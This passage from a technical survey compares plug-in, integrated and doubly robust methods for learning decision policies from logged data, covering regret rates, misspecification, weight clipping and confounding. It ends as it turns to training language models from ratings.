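The least-squares estimate of $\theta$ is the average of $x_i - Y_i$ over the records. It has mean zero and variance $\sigma^2/n$, so the expected regret of the plug-in method is $\sigma^2/2n$.

The integrated method has no such formula, so Hu and colleagues simulated it with $\sigma^2 = 1$, using 500 datasets at each of many sizes from 32 to 2,048 records. On a plot of log regret against log sample size, the slope was −1.02 for the plug-in method and −0.669 for the integrated method. At those slopes, going from the smallest to the largest sample divides the plug-in method's regret by about 70 and the integrated method's by about 16.

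The integrated method does worse because it leaves out most of the information about $\theta$ in the records. All values of $\theta$ between two neighbouring recorded values of $x$ give the same decisions on the records, so the method cannot distinguish between them. Only the roughly $nd/2$ records with $x$ between 0 and $d$ help it choose between a switch at 0 and a switch at some small $d$. Their values of $Y$ add up to about $nd^2/4$, with noise of about $\sigma\sqrt{nd/2}$. The total is distinguishable from the noise only if $d$ is at least of order $n^{-1/3}$, which leaves regret of order $n^{-2/3}$. The plug-in method uses every record, because the model implies that $x - Y$ has mean $\theta$ at every $x$. Without noise, the plug-in method would recover $\theta$ exactly from a single record and have no regret, while the integrated method would still have regret of order $1/n^2$.

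The general theorem covers problems in which the cost is linear in the decision, such as finding the fastest route when travel times are uncertain. Choosing one of several actions is a special case. If the true cost function belongs to a model family of limited complexity, regret shrinks at the following rates, apart from logarithmic factors:

| Margin exponent $\alpha$ | Integrated method | Plug-in method |
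|---|---|---|
| 0 | $n^{-1/2}$ | $n^{-1/2}$ |
| 1 | $n^{-2/3}$ | $n^{-1}$ |
| 2 | $n^{-3/4}$ | $n^{-3/2}$ |
| any | $n^{-(1+\alpha)/(2+\alpha)}$ | $n^{-(1+\alpha)/2}$ |

The results in the plug-in column also require the regression to be accurate at almost every $x$. Hu and colleagues show that linear models and decision trees generally meet this requirement. They also prove that no method can improve on the integrated rate if it relies only on the policy class containing the best policy. The plug-in method does better because it also relies on the shape of the cost function.

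Its advantage shrinks when the analyst knows less about that shape. If the cost function has $\beta$ derivatives and depends on $p$ features, a suitable flexible regression gives regret of order $n^{-\beta(1+\alpha)/(2\beta+p)}$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 2$, this rate is $n^{-0.67}$ for two features but only $n^{-0.29}$ for ten.

Hu and colleagues also simulated route-finding on a grid with 40 roads, whose travel costs depended on five features. Exact integrated optimization was too hard to compute, so they used a convex approximation called SPO+ (for "smart predict, then optimize"). The plug-in method had lower regret than SPO+ both when the two used the correct polynomial model and when they used a flexible kernel model. With the kernel model, its regret was only slightly higher than with the correct model.

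### The hardest problem at each sample size

These fast rates describe one fixed problem as records accumulate. A stricter standard is the method's regret on the hardest problem at each sample size. For a choice between two options whose estimated difference has standard error $s$, the largest possible expected regret is about $0.17s$, as the previous section showed, and it occurs when the true gap is about $0.75s$. The hardest problem therefore gets closer to a tie as the sample grows. Since $s$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, so does the worst-case regret, and Luedtke and Chambaz note that no faster worst-case rate is possible without something like a margin condition.

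The plug-in method also does well by this standard. Hirano and Porter (2009) showed that, for a broad class of smooth models, treating whenever an efficient estimate of the effect is positive asymptotically minimizes the largest possible regret. An efficient estimate has the smallest achievable large-sample variance, as the maximum likelihood estimate does in a correctly specified model.

That result assumes that unlimited data would reveal the effect. Sometimes even unlimited data would only narrow it to a range, for example when the data come from a population that differs from the one the policy will serve. *Optimal Decision Rules when Payoffs are Partially Identified* (2022) shows that plugging an efficient estimate into the ideal rule can then be suboptimal even in large samples. In its empirical application, the optimal decision was to treat male youths, but the plug-in decision was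 not to.

Luedtke and Chambaz also have a result that needs no margin condition, for a policy that maximizes an estimated value over a class that is not too complex. If the value estimates are good enough, which usually requires the doubly robust corrections of the next section, regret on any fixed problem shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt n$, the rate at which the standard error of the value estimate shrinks. With enough records, the chosen policy's regret is therefore much smaller than the uncertainty about its value.

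### Misspecification reverses the order

Suppose the third group in the opening example gains \$5,000 instead of \$1,500. The regression then predicts −\$2,000, +\$1,000 and +\$4,000, so the plug-in rule also makes an offer to the middle group, whose members lose \$1,000 each. The regret is \$333 per person in the population, out of a best possible gain of \$1,667, and more records will not reduce it. With enough records, an integrated method that chooses among the same straight lines would pick one that crosses zero between the second and third groups, and would have no regret. Least squares instead tilts the line to match the third group's large gain, even though making that group an offer is the right decision at either \$1,500 or \$5,000.

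*Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2023) proves a general version of this reversal for continuous decisions with nonlinear costs, such as how much stock to order. Its plug-in method fits a distribution from a chosen family by maximum likelihood, then chooses the decision with the lowest expected cost under that distribution. The paper compares this method with an integrated method that uses the same family, and with sample average approximation, which uses no model and chooses the decision with the lowest average cost on the records.

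If the family contains the truth, the plug-in method is best and sample average approximation is worst. The ordering is by *stochastic dominance*, meaning that in large samples the plug-in method is the least likely of the three to have regret above any given threshold. Close to the optimum, regret is a quadratic function of the error in the estimated parameters, and no well-behaved estimator has a smaller large-sample variance than maximum likelihood. All three methods have regret of order $1/n$ here, so the plug-in method reduces regret only by a constant factor.

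If the family does not contain the true distribution, the ranking of the methods reverses. The regret of sample average approximation still goes to zero, but the regret of the other two methods converges to constants, and the plug-in method's constant is at least as large as the integrated method's. Maximum likelihood converges to the distribution closest to the truth in Kullback-Leibler divergence, whereas the integrated method converges to the member of the family that leads to the best decision. Sample average approximation, which is model-free, is harder to use when decisions depend on the situation, because without a restricted class of rules it would memorize the best decision for each recorded situation.

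Most models are wrong to some degree, and which method has the lowest regret depends on how wrong the model is. Lan, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization*, compare the size of the misspecification with that of the sampling noise, which is of order $1/\sqrt n$. The plug-in method has the lowest regret when the misspecification is much smaller than the noise, as it does when the model is correct, and the highest when the misspecification is much larger. When the two are similar, the plug-in method has the least variance and the most bias, sample average approximation has the most variance and the least bias, and the integrated method is in between on both, so any of the three can have the lowest regret. In the paper's simulations of ordering stock for uncertain demand, the integrated method did best in this middle case.

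*Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion for finite samples. The integrated method does better on the two largest components of regret when the model is misspecified, but the plug-in method can do better when the model is nearly right. More data therefore favours the integrated method. If a model's bias is a third of the sampling noise with 1,000 records, it is more than three times the noise with 100,000, because the noise falls to a tenth of its earlier size while the bias stays the same.

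The kind of misspecification matters as well as its size. Lan and colleagues give an example in which the analyst assumes normally distributed outcomes with an unknown mean, but the true distribution is a tilted version that is never exactly normal. Shifting the fitted mean compensates for the tilt, so the bias in the decision is negligible compared with the noise. The reward gaps between actions matter too, as in the opening example. *On the Interplay Between Misspecification and Sub-optimality Gap in Linear Contextual Bandits* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2023) studies a learner that chooses actions one at a time and predicts rewards with a linear model of $d$ features. If the model's misspecification is below the order of $\Delta/\sqrt d$, where $\Delta$ is the smallest gap between the best and next-best actions, the paper's algorithm has essentially the same regret guarantee as with a correct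 model. Above that level, efficient learning is impossible in general.

The 2020 route-finding simulation also included a linear model without the polynomial terms. With this model, SPO+ had lower regret than the plug-in method, though Hu and colleagues warn that the best policy such a simple model can produce may still be poor.

### When the records show only one outcome

That simulation gave the analyst the travel cost of every road, and so the cost of any route. Logged feedback shows only the outcome of the action taken. Hu and colleagues left the case of logged feedback open in 2020.

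The fast rate for the plug-in method still holds, because the argument requires only accurate predictions for every action, however they are obtained. Luedtke and Chambaz state their version for data with one outcome per person, assuming that each action's propensity stays above some positive minimum. With good coverage, the missing outcomes increase the regret by only a constant factor. In the job-training experiment, where two thirds of people received an offer, the variance of an estimated effect is proportional to $1/(2/3) + 1/(1/3) = 4.5$. It would be proportional to 2 if we observed each person's earnings both with and without an offer, with independent noise of equal size. The missing outcomes therefore make the variance 2.25 times as large, and with $\alpha = 1$ the order of the regret grows by the same factor. With poor coverage, the increase can be far greater, as the section on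 penalizing uncertainty explains.

Logged feedback limits the integrated method more, because the method must then estimate the travel time a policy would have produced. With all outcomes on record, it can calculate that time for the recorded situations without a model. Hu, Kallus and colleagues (2024), in *Contextual Linear Optimization with Bandit Feedback*, adapt the method to records that contain only the total travel time of each trip. They assume that nothing unrecorded influenced both the choice of route and the travel times, and that past routes varied enough to reveal the travel time of every alternative. They estimate a policy's travel time from a fitted model, from reweighted records, or from a doubly robust combination of the two.

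Their bound on the integrated method's regret is the sum of the complexity of the policy class, the regret of the best policy in the class, and the error in the estimated costs. Under a margin condition, the complexity term can shrink faster than $1/\sqrt n$ if the class contains the best policy overall, but it shrinks only at the $1/\sqrt n$ rate if the class does not.

In the accompanying simulation, the integrated method uses two models. A *value model* estimates each policy's cost, and a *policy model* determines which policies are available. The plug-in method uses only the policy model, which it fits to the records by regression. The next table gives regret as a percentage of the best policy's cost, for simulations with 1,600 records of randomly chosen routes. A misspecified model lacks two of the polynomial terms.

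| Misspecified model | Plug-in | Integrated, fitted costs | Integrated, doubly robust costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.35% | 0.16% | 0.20% |
| Policy model | 8.34% | 0.54% | 0.84% |
| Value model | 0.35% | 7.47% | 6.36% |
| Both | 8.34% | 7.41% | 6.46% |

The plug-in method loses its advantage under correct specification in the top row, where both integrated versions have lower regret. The paper's theorem covers only the integrated method, so it doesn't explain this result. The ranking also depends on how the methods use the structure of the problem. Hu and colleagues tried versions that treat the 70 possible routes as unrelated actions, as in an ordinary logged bandit problem, instead of as sums of shared roads. The plug-in method then did best, with regret of 3.53% against 5.08% and 5.56% for the integrated versions. All three regrets were far higher than those in the top row, so using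 the shared roads mattered more than the choice of method.

The integrated method reduces regret under misspecification from 8.34% to 0.54% in the second row, where the value model is correct. Most of that benefit disappears when the value model is misspecified too, because the method then optimizes a biased estimate of cost. The version that uses fitted costs is still a plug-in method in the broad sense, like training a language model against a reward model.

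Hu and colleagues recommend pairing a flexible value model, which reduces bias, with a simpler policy model, which is easier to optimize. When the value model was misspecified, doubly robust cost estimates lowered regret by about one percentage point compared with fitted costs. They raised regret slightly when the value model was correct, because the doubly robust correction adds noise.

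## Correcting a fitted reward with its own errors

An analyst can compare a reward model's predictions with recorded rewards only for actions the logging policy took. The doubly robust estimator uses these differences to correct the model's estimate of a policy's value.

### Building the score

Suppose a company is considering a policy that always takes the same action. The company's reward model predicts that this action succeeds 80% of the time, but the true rate is 50%. The company has 1,000 records from a logging policy that took the action 10% of the time, with a reward of 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. A typical dataset therefore contains 100 records of the action, 50 of them successes.

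Every record gets a score, which starts at the prediction of 0.8. If the logging policy took some other action, the score stays there. If it took the action in question, the analyst computes the residual, which is the recorded reward minus the prediction: 0.2 after a success and −0.8 after a failure. Dividing by the propensity of 0.1 gives 2 or −8, because each such record has to represent ten situations. Adding this to the prediction gives a score of 2.8 or −7.2. No reward can take either value, but the average of the scores is right:

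$$\frac{900 \times 0.8 + 50 \times 2.8 + 50 \times (-7.2)}{1{,}000} = 0.5.$$

For any policy $\pi$, the score of record $i$ is

$$\hat\Gamma_i(\pi) = \underbrace{\sum_a \pi(a \mid x_i)\,\hat r(x_i,a)}_{\text{prediction}} + \underbrace{\frac{\pi(a_i \mid x_i)}{\hat\mu(a_i \mid x_i)}}_{\text{weight}}\;\underbrace{\big(r_i - \hat r(x_i,a_i)\big)}_{\text{residual}},$$

where $\hat\mu$ is the known or estimated propensity. The doubly robust estimate of $V(\pi)$ is the average of the scores. Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, applied this estimator to policy learning. Statisticians had used the same form since the 1970s and also call it augmented inverse propensity weighting. It needs numerical rewards, so the next section adapts it to comparisons of answers.

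Dudík and colleagues' variance formula gives the doubly robust estimate a standard error of 0.058. Random noise in the rewards alone would give 0.05. The rest comes from chance variation in how often the action appears in the records, which matters only because the model is wrong. Inverse propensity weighting has a larger standard error here, 0.069, because it is equivalent to using a reward model that predicts zero everywhere, and zero is further from 0.5 than the fitted model's prediction of 0.8. If the fitted model's errors were larger than the rewards themselves, the doubly robust estimate would be noisier than inverse propensity weighting.

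### Why the bias is a product

As before, let $\delta(x,a) = \hat r(x,a) - r^*(x,a)$ be the error of the reward model. Let $\eta(x,a) = 1 - \mu(a \mid x)/\hat\mu(a \mid x)$ be the proportional error in the propensity. In situation $x$, the prediction for action $a$ contributes $\pi\hat r$ to the average score. The logging policy takes the action with probability $\mu$, and the residual then averages $-\delta$, so the correction contributes $-\pi\,\frac{\mu}{\hat\mu}\,\delta$. The sum of the two is

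$$\pi\Big(\hat r - \frac{\mu}{\hat\mu}\,\delta\Big) = \pi\,\big(r^* + \delta\,\eta\big), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \mathbb{E}\big[\hat V_{\text{DR}}(\pi)\big] - V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_a \pi(a \mid x)\,\delta(x,a)\,\eta(x,a)\Big].$$

The bias is zero if either the reward model or the propensities are exactly right, which is why the estimator is called doubly robust. The next table shows the average estimates in the example when the analyst uses several different propensities. The correct propensity is 0.1.

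| Propensity used | Plug-in | Inverse propensity weighting | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| 0.05 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 0.025 | 0.80 | 2.00 | −0.40 |

With a propensity of 0.2, the reward error is 0.3 and the propensity error is 0.5, so the bias is their product, 0.15. If the assumed propensity is too high, the correction removes only part of the reward model's error, so the estimate falls between the truth and the model's prediction. If it is too low, the correction overshoots, and once it is less than half the true propensity, the corrected estimate is worse than the plug-in estimate, so combining two wrong models is not always safer than relying on one.

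Orthogonality follows because the bias depends on the product of the two functions' errors. If either function is right, changing the other has no effect on the average estimate. If both are slightly wrong, the bias is a small number times a small number. Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning*, state the general condition that the average score has zero derivative in every direction at the true nuisance functions. The doubly robust score meets this condition, but inverse propensity weighting does not, because its bias is the average of $-r^*\eta$ over the policy's actions, which is proportional to the propensity error.

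A standard error shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, but flexible regressions usually converge more slowly. If a reward model's error shrinks like $n^{-1/4}$, it is about 0.1 with 10,000 records, ten times $1/\sqrt n$, and the plug-in estimate can have a bias of that size. If the propensity error is also about 0.1, the product of the two errors is only about 0.01, the same size as $1/\sqrt n$. The usual benchmark is therefore that both errors shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$, though Athey and Wager note that one may converge more slowly if the other converges faster. In a randomized experiment with known propensities, the propensity error $\eta$ is zero, and even a badly misspecified reward model causes no bias.

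The benchmark is hard to verify when the propensities are unknown. Ahrens and colleagues warn that common machine-learning methods with default settings may fail to meet it, and that no known method meets it when there are many features and the true function has no simplifying structure. When they re-analysed a study of how pay affects how quickly jobs are filled on an online labour market, different but reasonable machine-learning methods for the nuisance functions led to substantially different estimates.

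The bias formula also assumes that the analyst did not fit $\hat r$ and $\hat\mu$ to the records that go into the average. If a very flexible model memorizes every recorded reward, all the residuals are zero, so the correction disappears and the doubly robust estimate equals the plug-in estimate. Cross-fitting prevents this. The analyst divides the records into, for example, ten parts, fits both nuisance functions on nine of them, computes scores for the tenth, and repeats this until every record has a score from functions fitted without it. *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Causal Parameters* (2016) combines cross-fitting with orthogonal scores in a general method, now known as double machine learning.

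Cross-fitting alone does not fix misspecification. The weighted residuals do, provided that the propensities are right and the labels are undistorted.

### Choosing the policy with the highest corrected estimate

Kitagawa and Tetenov analyse *empirical welfare maximization*, the simplest way to choose a policy with these tools. When the propensities are known, it picks the policy $\hat\pi$ in the class $\Pi$ with the highest inverse-propensity estimate.

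Adding the same constant to everyone's reward can change the rule this method chooses, because a rule's weights average 1 in expectation but may not in a given sample. Kitagawa and Tetenov therefore subtract the sample's average reward first, and they used this version to find the linear rule for the job-training programme. Subtracting the average is equivalent to using a doubly robust score whose reward model predicts the same reward for everyone.

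An accurate estimate for each policy separately is not enough to guarantee low regret. If $\pi^*$ is the best policy in the class, then

$$V(\pi^*) - V(\hat\pi) = \big[V(\pi^*) - \hat V(\pi^*)\big] + \big[\hat V(\pi^*) - \hat V(\hat\pi)\big] + \big[\hat V(\hat\pi) - V(\hat\pi)\big].$$

The middle bracket cannot be positive, because $\hat\pi$ has the highest estimate. The first bracket concerns one fixed policy and averages zero if the estimates are unbiased. The last is the disappointment of the optimizer's curse. To limit it without knowing which policy will win, one needs a bound that holds for all policies at once:

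$$\text{Regret}(\hat\pi) \le 2\,\max_{\pi \in \Pi}\big|\hat V(\pi) - V(\pi)\big|.$$

The size of this maximum depends on how varied the policies are. Two rules that make the same choice for nearly everyone have nearly the same error, so even an infinite class can behave like a small one. Variety is usually measured by the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of people whom the class can divide into treated and untreated in every possible way. For linear rules in education and past earnings, it is 3. A straight line can divide three people who don't all lie on one line in all eight ways, but no set of four people can be divided in all sixteen.

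Kitagawa and Tetenov prove that average regret is at most a constant times

$$\frac{M}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{VC}(\Pi)}{n}},$$

where $M$ is the range of possible rewards and $\kappa$ is the smallest propensity. They also show that no method can have worst-case regret of a smaller order than $\sqrt{\mathrm{VC}(\Pi)/n}$. To see where the square root comes from, suppose that the class permits a separate decision for each of $d$ equally large groups. Each group has $n/d$ records, so the standard error of its estimated effect is proportional to $\sqrt{d/n}$. Worst-case regret is about 0.17 standard errors in every group, and therefore also on average.

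When the analyst has to estimate the propensities, Kitagawa and Tetenov's bound shrinks only as fast as the errors in those estimates, because the errors affect the inverse-propensity estimate to first order. If the analyst instead maximizes the effects predicted by a regression, the bound shrinks only as fast as the regression's errors.

Athey and Wager restore the $1/\sqrt n$ rate with doubly robust scores. For a choice between an offer ($a=1$) and no offer ($a=0$), they give each person an estimated effect,

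$$\hat\Gamma_i = \hat r(x_i,1) - \hat r(x_i,0) + \hat w_i\,\big(r_i - \hat r(x_i,a_i)\big), \qquad \hat w_i = \begin{cases} 1/\hat\mu(1 \mid x_i) & \text{if } a_i = 1,\\ -1/\hat\mu(0 \mid x_i) & \text{if } a_i = 0,\end{cases}$$

with cross-fitted $\hat r$ and $\hat\mu$. They then choose

$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi}\; \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \big(2\pi(x_i) - 1\big)\,\hat\Gamma_i.$$

The factor $2\pi(x_i)-1$ is $+1$ for people to whom the rule makes an offer and $-1$ for the rest. Choosing the rule is a weighted classification problem, where the goal is to predict the sign of each person's score and the penalty for a mistake is the size of the score. The problem is not convex, and the guarantee covers only exact solutions.

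If both actions have propensities above some positive minimum and the nuisance functions meet the product condition, regret in large samples is at most of order $\sqrt{S\cdot\mathrm{VC}(\Pi)/n}$, where $S$ is the variance of the scores under the best policy. The proof starts with ideal scores, which use the true $r^*$ and $\mu$ and whose sampling noise accounts for the whole bound. Replacing the true functions with estimates adds three terms. The first multiplies errors in the weights by random noise in the rewards, and the second multiplies errors in the reward model by chance variation in which actions the logging policy took. With cross-fitting, both have mean zero for every fixed policy. Because the errors shrink as the sample grows, both terms also shrink faster than the sampling noise in the ideal scores, even at their maximum over the policy class.

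The remaining term is the product of the two errors, which does not average zero. Writing $\delta_i$ for the reward model's error on record $i$ and $\omega_i$ for the error in its weight, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

$$\bigg|\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \big(2\pi(x_i)-1\big)\,\delta_i\,\omega_i\bigg| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \delta_i^2}\;\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \omega_i^2}.$$

The policy affects only the signs on the left and does not appear on the right, so the bound holds whichever policy the search selects. The plug-in method has a similar bound for all policies at once, but it contains only the reward error, which may be of order $n^{-1/4}$ rather than $n^{-1/2}$. Athey and Wager note that inverse propensity weighting with estimated propensities can also evaluate a single policy efficiently, but they consider it far from obvious whether this extends to a whole class of policies.

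Even with known propensities, the correction can tighten the bound. When effects are small, the bound for inverse propensity weighting depends on the average squared reward, while the doubly robust bound depends only on the variance of rewards around their predictions. If rewards average three times their standard deviation, the average squared reward is ten times the variance, so the inverse propensity weighting bound is about 3.2 times as large as the doubly robust bound.

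None of this removes the optimizer's curse, but the $\sqrt{\mathrm{VC}(\Pi)/n}$ bound limits how much damage the search can do.

### Results on real data

Athey and Wager applied their method to California's GAIN programme, which gave people places at rates that varied by county. To create a realistic problem with unknown propensities, they withheld the county and estimated the propensities from 28 other characteristics. They set the cost of a place at \$140 a quarter, roughly the average effect on earnings, so that a rule could produce a gain only by picking the right people.

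The nuisance functions may need information that the policy must not use, such as race. White registrants got a place more often than others (81% against 76%), and among registrants without a place, white registrants earned more (\$900 a quarter against \$790). If the model left out race, part of this difference in earnings could look like an effect of the programme. Athey and Wager therefore included race and gender in the nuisance functions but excluded them from the decision trees that assign places.

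The next table compares four rules by ten-fold cross-validation. Each figure is the average net effect per quarter, with the sign reversed for people the rule doesn't select, which equals twice the gain over assigning places by coin toss. A depth-2 tree sorts people using at most two yes-or-no questions about each person. The causal forest predicts each person's effect from many trees, and its rule selects everyone whose predicted effect is above the cost.

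| Rule | Estimated propensities | True county propensities |
|---|---|---|
| Causal forest, plug-in | \$95 | \$80 |
| Depth-2 tree, inverse propensity weighting | \$73 | \$55 |
| Depth-1 tree, doubly robust | \$65 | \$50 |
| Depth-2 tree, doubly robust | \$98 | \$81 |

The doubly robust tree did better than the tree based on inverse propensity weighting, but only about as well as the plug-in rule. This ranking is tentative because each figure has a standard error of \$26 to \$28. The doubly robust tree's practical advantages are that officials can explain and apply it and that it does not use race or gender. Every rule looked \$15 to \$18 better with the estimated propensities than with the true propensities, so the recorded characteristics did not fully make up for the missing county.

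The chosen rule also varied with the sample. Of the ten doubly robust depth-1 trees fitted during cross-validation, six gave places to high-school graduates and four to people with children. The depth-2 trees were more stable with doubly robust scores than with inverse propensity weighting.

Dudík and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison on nine standard classification datasets with 214 to 20,000 examples. For each example, they drew a label at random and revealed only whether it was correct, which imitates logged feedback with known propensities. Plug-in estimates of a classifier's error rate from a linear reward model were off by 6 to 28 percentage points, while inverse propensity weighting and the doubly robust estimator were almost unbiased. On the largest dataset, which has 26 classes, the root mean squared error was 0.213 for the plug-in estimate, 0.049 for inverse propensity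 weighting and 0.030 for the doubly robust estimate. On the two smallest datasets, the plug-in estimate was more accurate than inverse propensity weighting despite its bias.

They then trained classifiers on the estimated losses. Doubly robust estimates led to lower error than inverse propensity weighting on all nine datasets, with both learning algorithms. On a dataset of handwritten digits, switching from inverse propensity weighting to doubly robust estimates cut one algorithm's error from 64% to 9%, although the two estimators had been equally accurate at evaluating a fixed classifier.

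The coding of the outcome probably explains part of this gap. A wrong label counted as a loss of 1 and a right one as a loss of 0. Inverse propensity weighting assigns a loss of 0 to every untried label, so when the random label was right, all labels got a loss of 0 and the example carried no information. The doubly robust estimate fills in the untried labels with predictions. Kitagawa and Tetenov subtracted the average reward because of this same sensitivity of inverse propensity weighting to an added constant.

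Dudík and colleagues left the plug-in method out of the second test because its value estimates had been so poor. But a method can estimate values poorly and still choose well, so their results do not establish that doubly robust scores choose better than a fitted model. In the GAIN data and in the route-finding simulations of the previous section, the two methods' results were often close.

### Rare actions and clipped weights

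The correction depends on having seen the action. If rewards vary around their mean with standard deviation $\sigma$, reward noise alone gives the doubly robust estimate a standard error of

$$\sigma\sqrt{C(\pi)/n},$$

where $C(\pi)$ is the coverage coefficient. In the opening example, $\sigma$ is 0.5 and the coefficient is 10, which gives 0.05. If the logging policy had taken the action only 0.1% of the time, the coefficient would be 1,000 and the standard error 0.5, or 0.58 by the full formula.

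With 1,000 records, the action appears once on average. In 37% of datasets it does not appear, and the corrected estimate stays at 0.8. In another 37% it appears exactly once, and the corrected estimate is either 1.0 or 0. The corrected estimate is right on average, but the plug-in estimate, which is always off by 0.3, is usually closer. In this example, the correction reduces the root mean squared error only if the action is expected to appear about four times or more.

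Choosing the action with the highest estimate makes this worse. Suppose there are twenty such rare actions, each truly worth 0.5, and the model rates each at 0.8. About two times in three, at least one of them will get an estimate of 1.2 or more because all of its few records happen to be successes. That action would then rank above a well-recorded action that succeeds 95% of the time.

A common remedy is to *clip* the weights, replacing any weight above a cap with the cap. Clipping is equivalent to using a propensity that is too high, so the product formula gives the resulting bias. The next table shows the effect for the action with a propensity of 0.1%, whose true weight is 1,000.

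| Cap on the weight | Average estimate | Standard error | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plug-in) | 0.80 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.77 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| 210 | 0.74 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| None | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

Capping the weights at 100 removes nine tenths of the noise but also nine tenths of the correction. The best cap, about 210, is only slightly better than no correction. Clipping limits the effect of extreme weights, but it cannot supply the missing information about the action.

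Clipping moves a doubly robust estimate toward the reward model's prediction, so a rare action that the model overrates keeps a high estimate. An inverse-propensity estimate moves toward zero instead, and with a cap of 100, the rare action's estimate averages 0.05. If all rewards are positive, this makes the search less likely to choose rare actions. The section on penalizing uncertainty covers methods that do this deliberately.

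Kitagawa and Tetenov use a stricter version, called trimming, when the propensities are estimated. They ignore records whose estimated propensity is too close to 0 or 1, and the cut-off becomes less strict as the sample grows. They consider trimming unnecessary in practice when coverage is good.

With a language model, the developer can often compute the reference policy's probabilities exactly, so the propensity error is zero. However, the weights on whole answers are very large, and the same problem arises with decisions over several time steps.

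Extreme weights also arise when one person's treatment affects others, as when one pupil's place in an anti-bullying programme changes how classmates behave. Zhang and Imai (2025), in *Individualized Policy Evaluation and Learning under Clustered Network Interference*, show that the standard estimator then uses only groups where every member's treatment matches the policy's assignment. If a coin toss decides the treatment of each of ten pupils, a group has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching a given assignment, and a matching group gets a weight of 1,024. Zhang and Imai avoid this by assuming that each person's average outcome is a sum of separate effects, one for each group member's treatment. With this assumption, a doubly robust version of the estimator keeps regret at the usual $1/\sqrt n$ rate.

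### Large policy classes

A richer class may contain a better policy, but it also makes the search more prone to error. Kitagawa and Tetenov's regret bound doubles when the VC dimension quadruples. If the dimension grows like $\sqrt n$, the bound shrinks only like $n^{-1/4}$. Athey and Wager's guarantee requires the dimension to grow more slowly than $\sqrt n$. The complexity of a decision tree roughly doubles with each extra level, so its depth can grow only in proportion to the logarithm of the sample size.

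If the class contains every possible rule and situations vary continuously, worst-case regret does not go to zero as the sample grows, because the best rule may be too irregular to learn from any finite sample. The bounds therefore guarantee little for a policy as flexible as a language model unless something else restricts the search.

Policies that set an amount, such as a tax rate or the length of a course, add another difficulty because hardly anyone in the records received exactly the amount that a new policy would assign. Ai, Fang and Xie (2024), in *Data-Driven Policy Learning for Continuous Treatments*, use people who received a similar amount, within a window of width $h$. Regret then has three sources. The class $\Pi$ of policies under consideration may exclude the best one. The estimates have sampling noise of order $\sqrt{\mathrm{VC}(\Pi)/(nh)}$, as if there were only $nh$ records.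 People who received similar amounts also differ somewhat from those who received the exact amount, which causes a bias that grows with $h$. A richer class increases the noise and calls for a wider window, so the analyst must choose the class and the window together. Ai and colleagues use the method to assign lengths of training with the job-training data.

### Unrecorded causes of the logged choice

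Double robustness protects against errors in two fitted functions, but each relies on the records containing everything that influenced both the choice of action and the reward. Kitagawa and Tetenov state this assumption and note that it is untestable, and often controversial, outside randomized experiments.

Suppose that in the opening example half of the people are motivated, but the records don't show who. The action succeeds for 70% of motivated people and 30% of the others, so its true value is still 0.5. But the logging policy took it for 15% of motivated people and 5% of the others. Motivated people therefore make up three quarters of those who received it, and its recorded success rate is 60%. A perfectly fitted reward model, inverse propensity weighting with the overall propensity of 0.1, and the doubly robust estimator all give 0.6. Their agreement is not evidence that they are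 right, and more records would not correct the error.

A source of randomness that affects the reward only through its effect on the action can sometimes solve the problem. In the job-training experiment, the random offer changed who took part. Athey and Wager have a version of their score for such cases. It assumes that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, training has the same average effect on those whose participation depends on the offer as on everyone else.

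If unrecorded causes could have affected both who received an action and how it turned out, the data may determine a policy's value only within bounds. Suppose an action succeeded for 60% of the 10% of people who received it. It might have succeeded for all of the other 90% or for none of them, so without further assumptions, the success rate of giving it to everyone could be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.96. Ben-Michael (2025), in *Partial identification via conditional linear programs*, computes such bounds separately for each situation. Plugging fitted functions into the bounds would leave a bias proportional to the fitting error, so he corrects them with weighted residuals, as in the doubly robust score. The decision maker can then choose the policy with the highest lower bound. This choice is pessimistic about unrecorded causes, which a larger sample does not remove.

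## Doubly robust training from comparisons of answers

The doubly robust score needs a numerical reward for each recorded action. Some text data have one, such as readers' ratings, and Lin and colleagues used them in an early doubly robust method for training language models. Let $a_i$ be a text, $r_i$ a reader's rating of it and $\mu(a)$ the probability of assigning text $a$ to a reader. For a language model $\pi$, they estimate the average rating as

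$$\hat V(\pi) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{\pi(a_i)}{\mu(a_i)}\big(r_i - \hat r(a_i)\big) + \frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m \frac{\pi(\tilde a_j)}{\pi_0(\tilde a_j)}\,\hat r(\tilde a_j).$$

The first sum is the usual correction, and the second is the plug-in estimate, which should average $\hat r$ over texts from $\pi$. Because $\pi$ changes at every training step, Lin and colleagues instead draw the texts $\tilde a_j$ from a fixed model $\pi_0$ and reweight them.

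If experimenters assign texts at random, they know $\mu$. They can then fit the rating model to data from readers who chose their own texts, such as forum users who upvote posts, without biasing the estimate. The estimate also has lower variance than inverse propensity weighting if $m$ is much larger than $n$ and $\hat r$ predicts ratings better than a constant.

Random assignment does not guarantee coverage. If experimenters pick texts uniformly from a corpus of 1,000, $\mu$ is 1/1,000 for each of those texts and zero for all others, but a language model gives almost all its probability to texts outside the corpus. Lin and colleagues consider coverage unlikely to be a problem, partly because developers often fine-tune the model on similar texts first. But drawing conclusions about new texts requires treating the corpus as a sample from a wider distribution and estimating that distribution,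 so the propensities are no longer known by design.

### The probability of beating the reference policy

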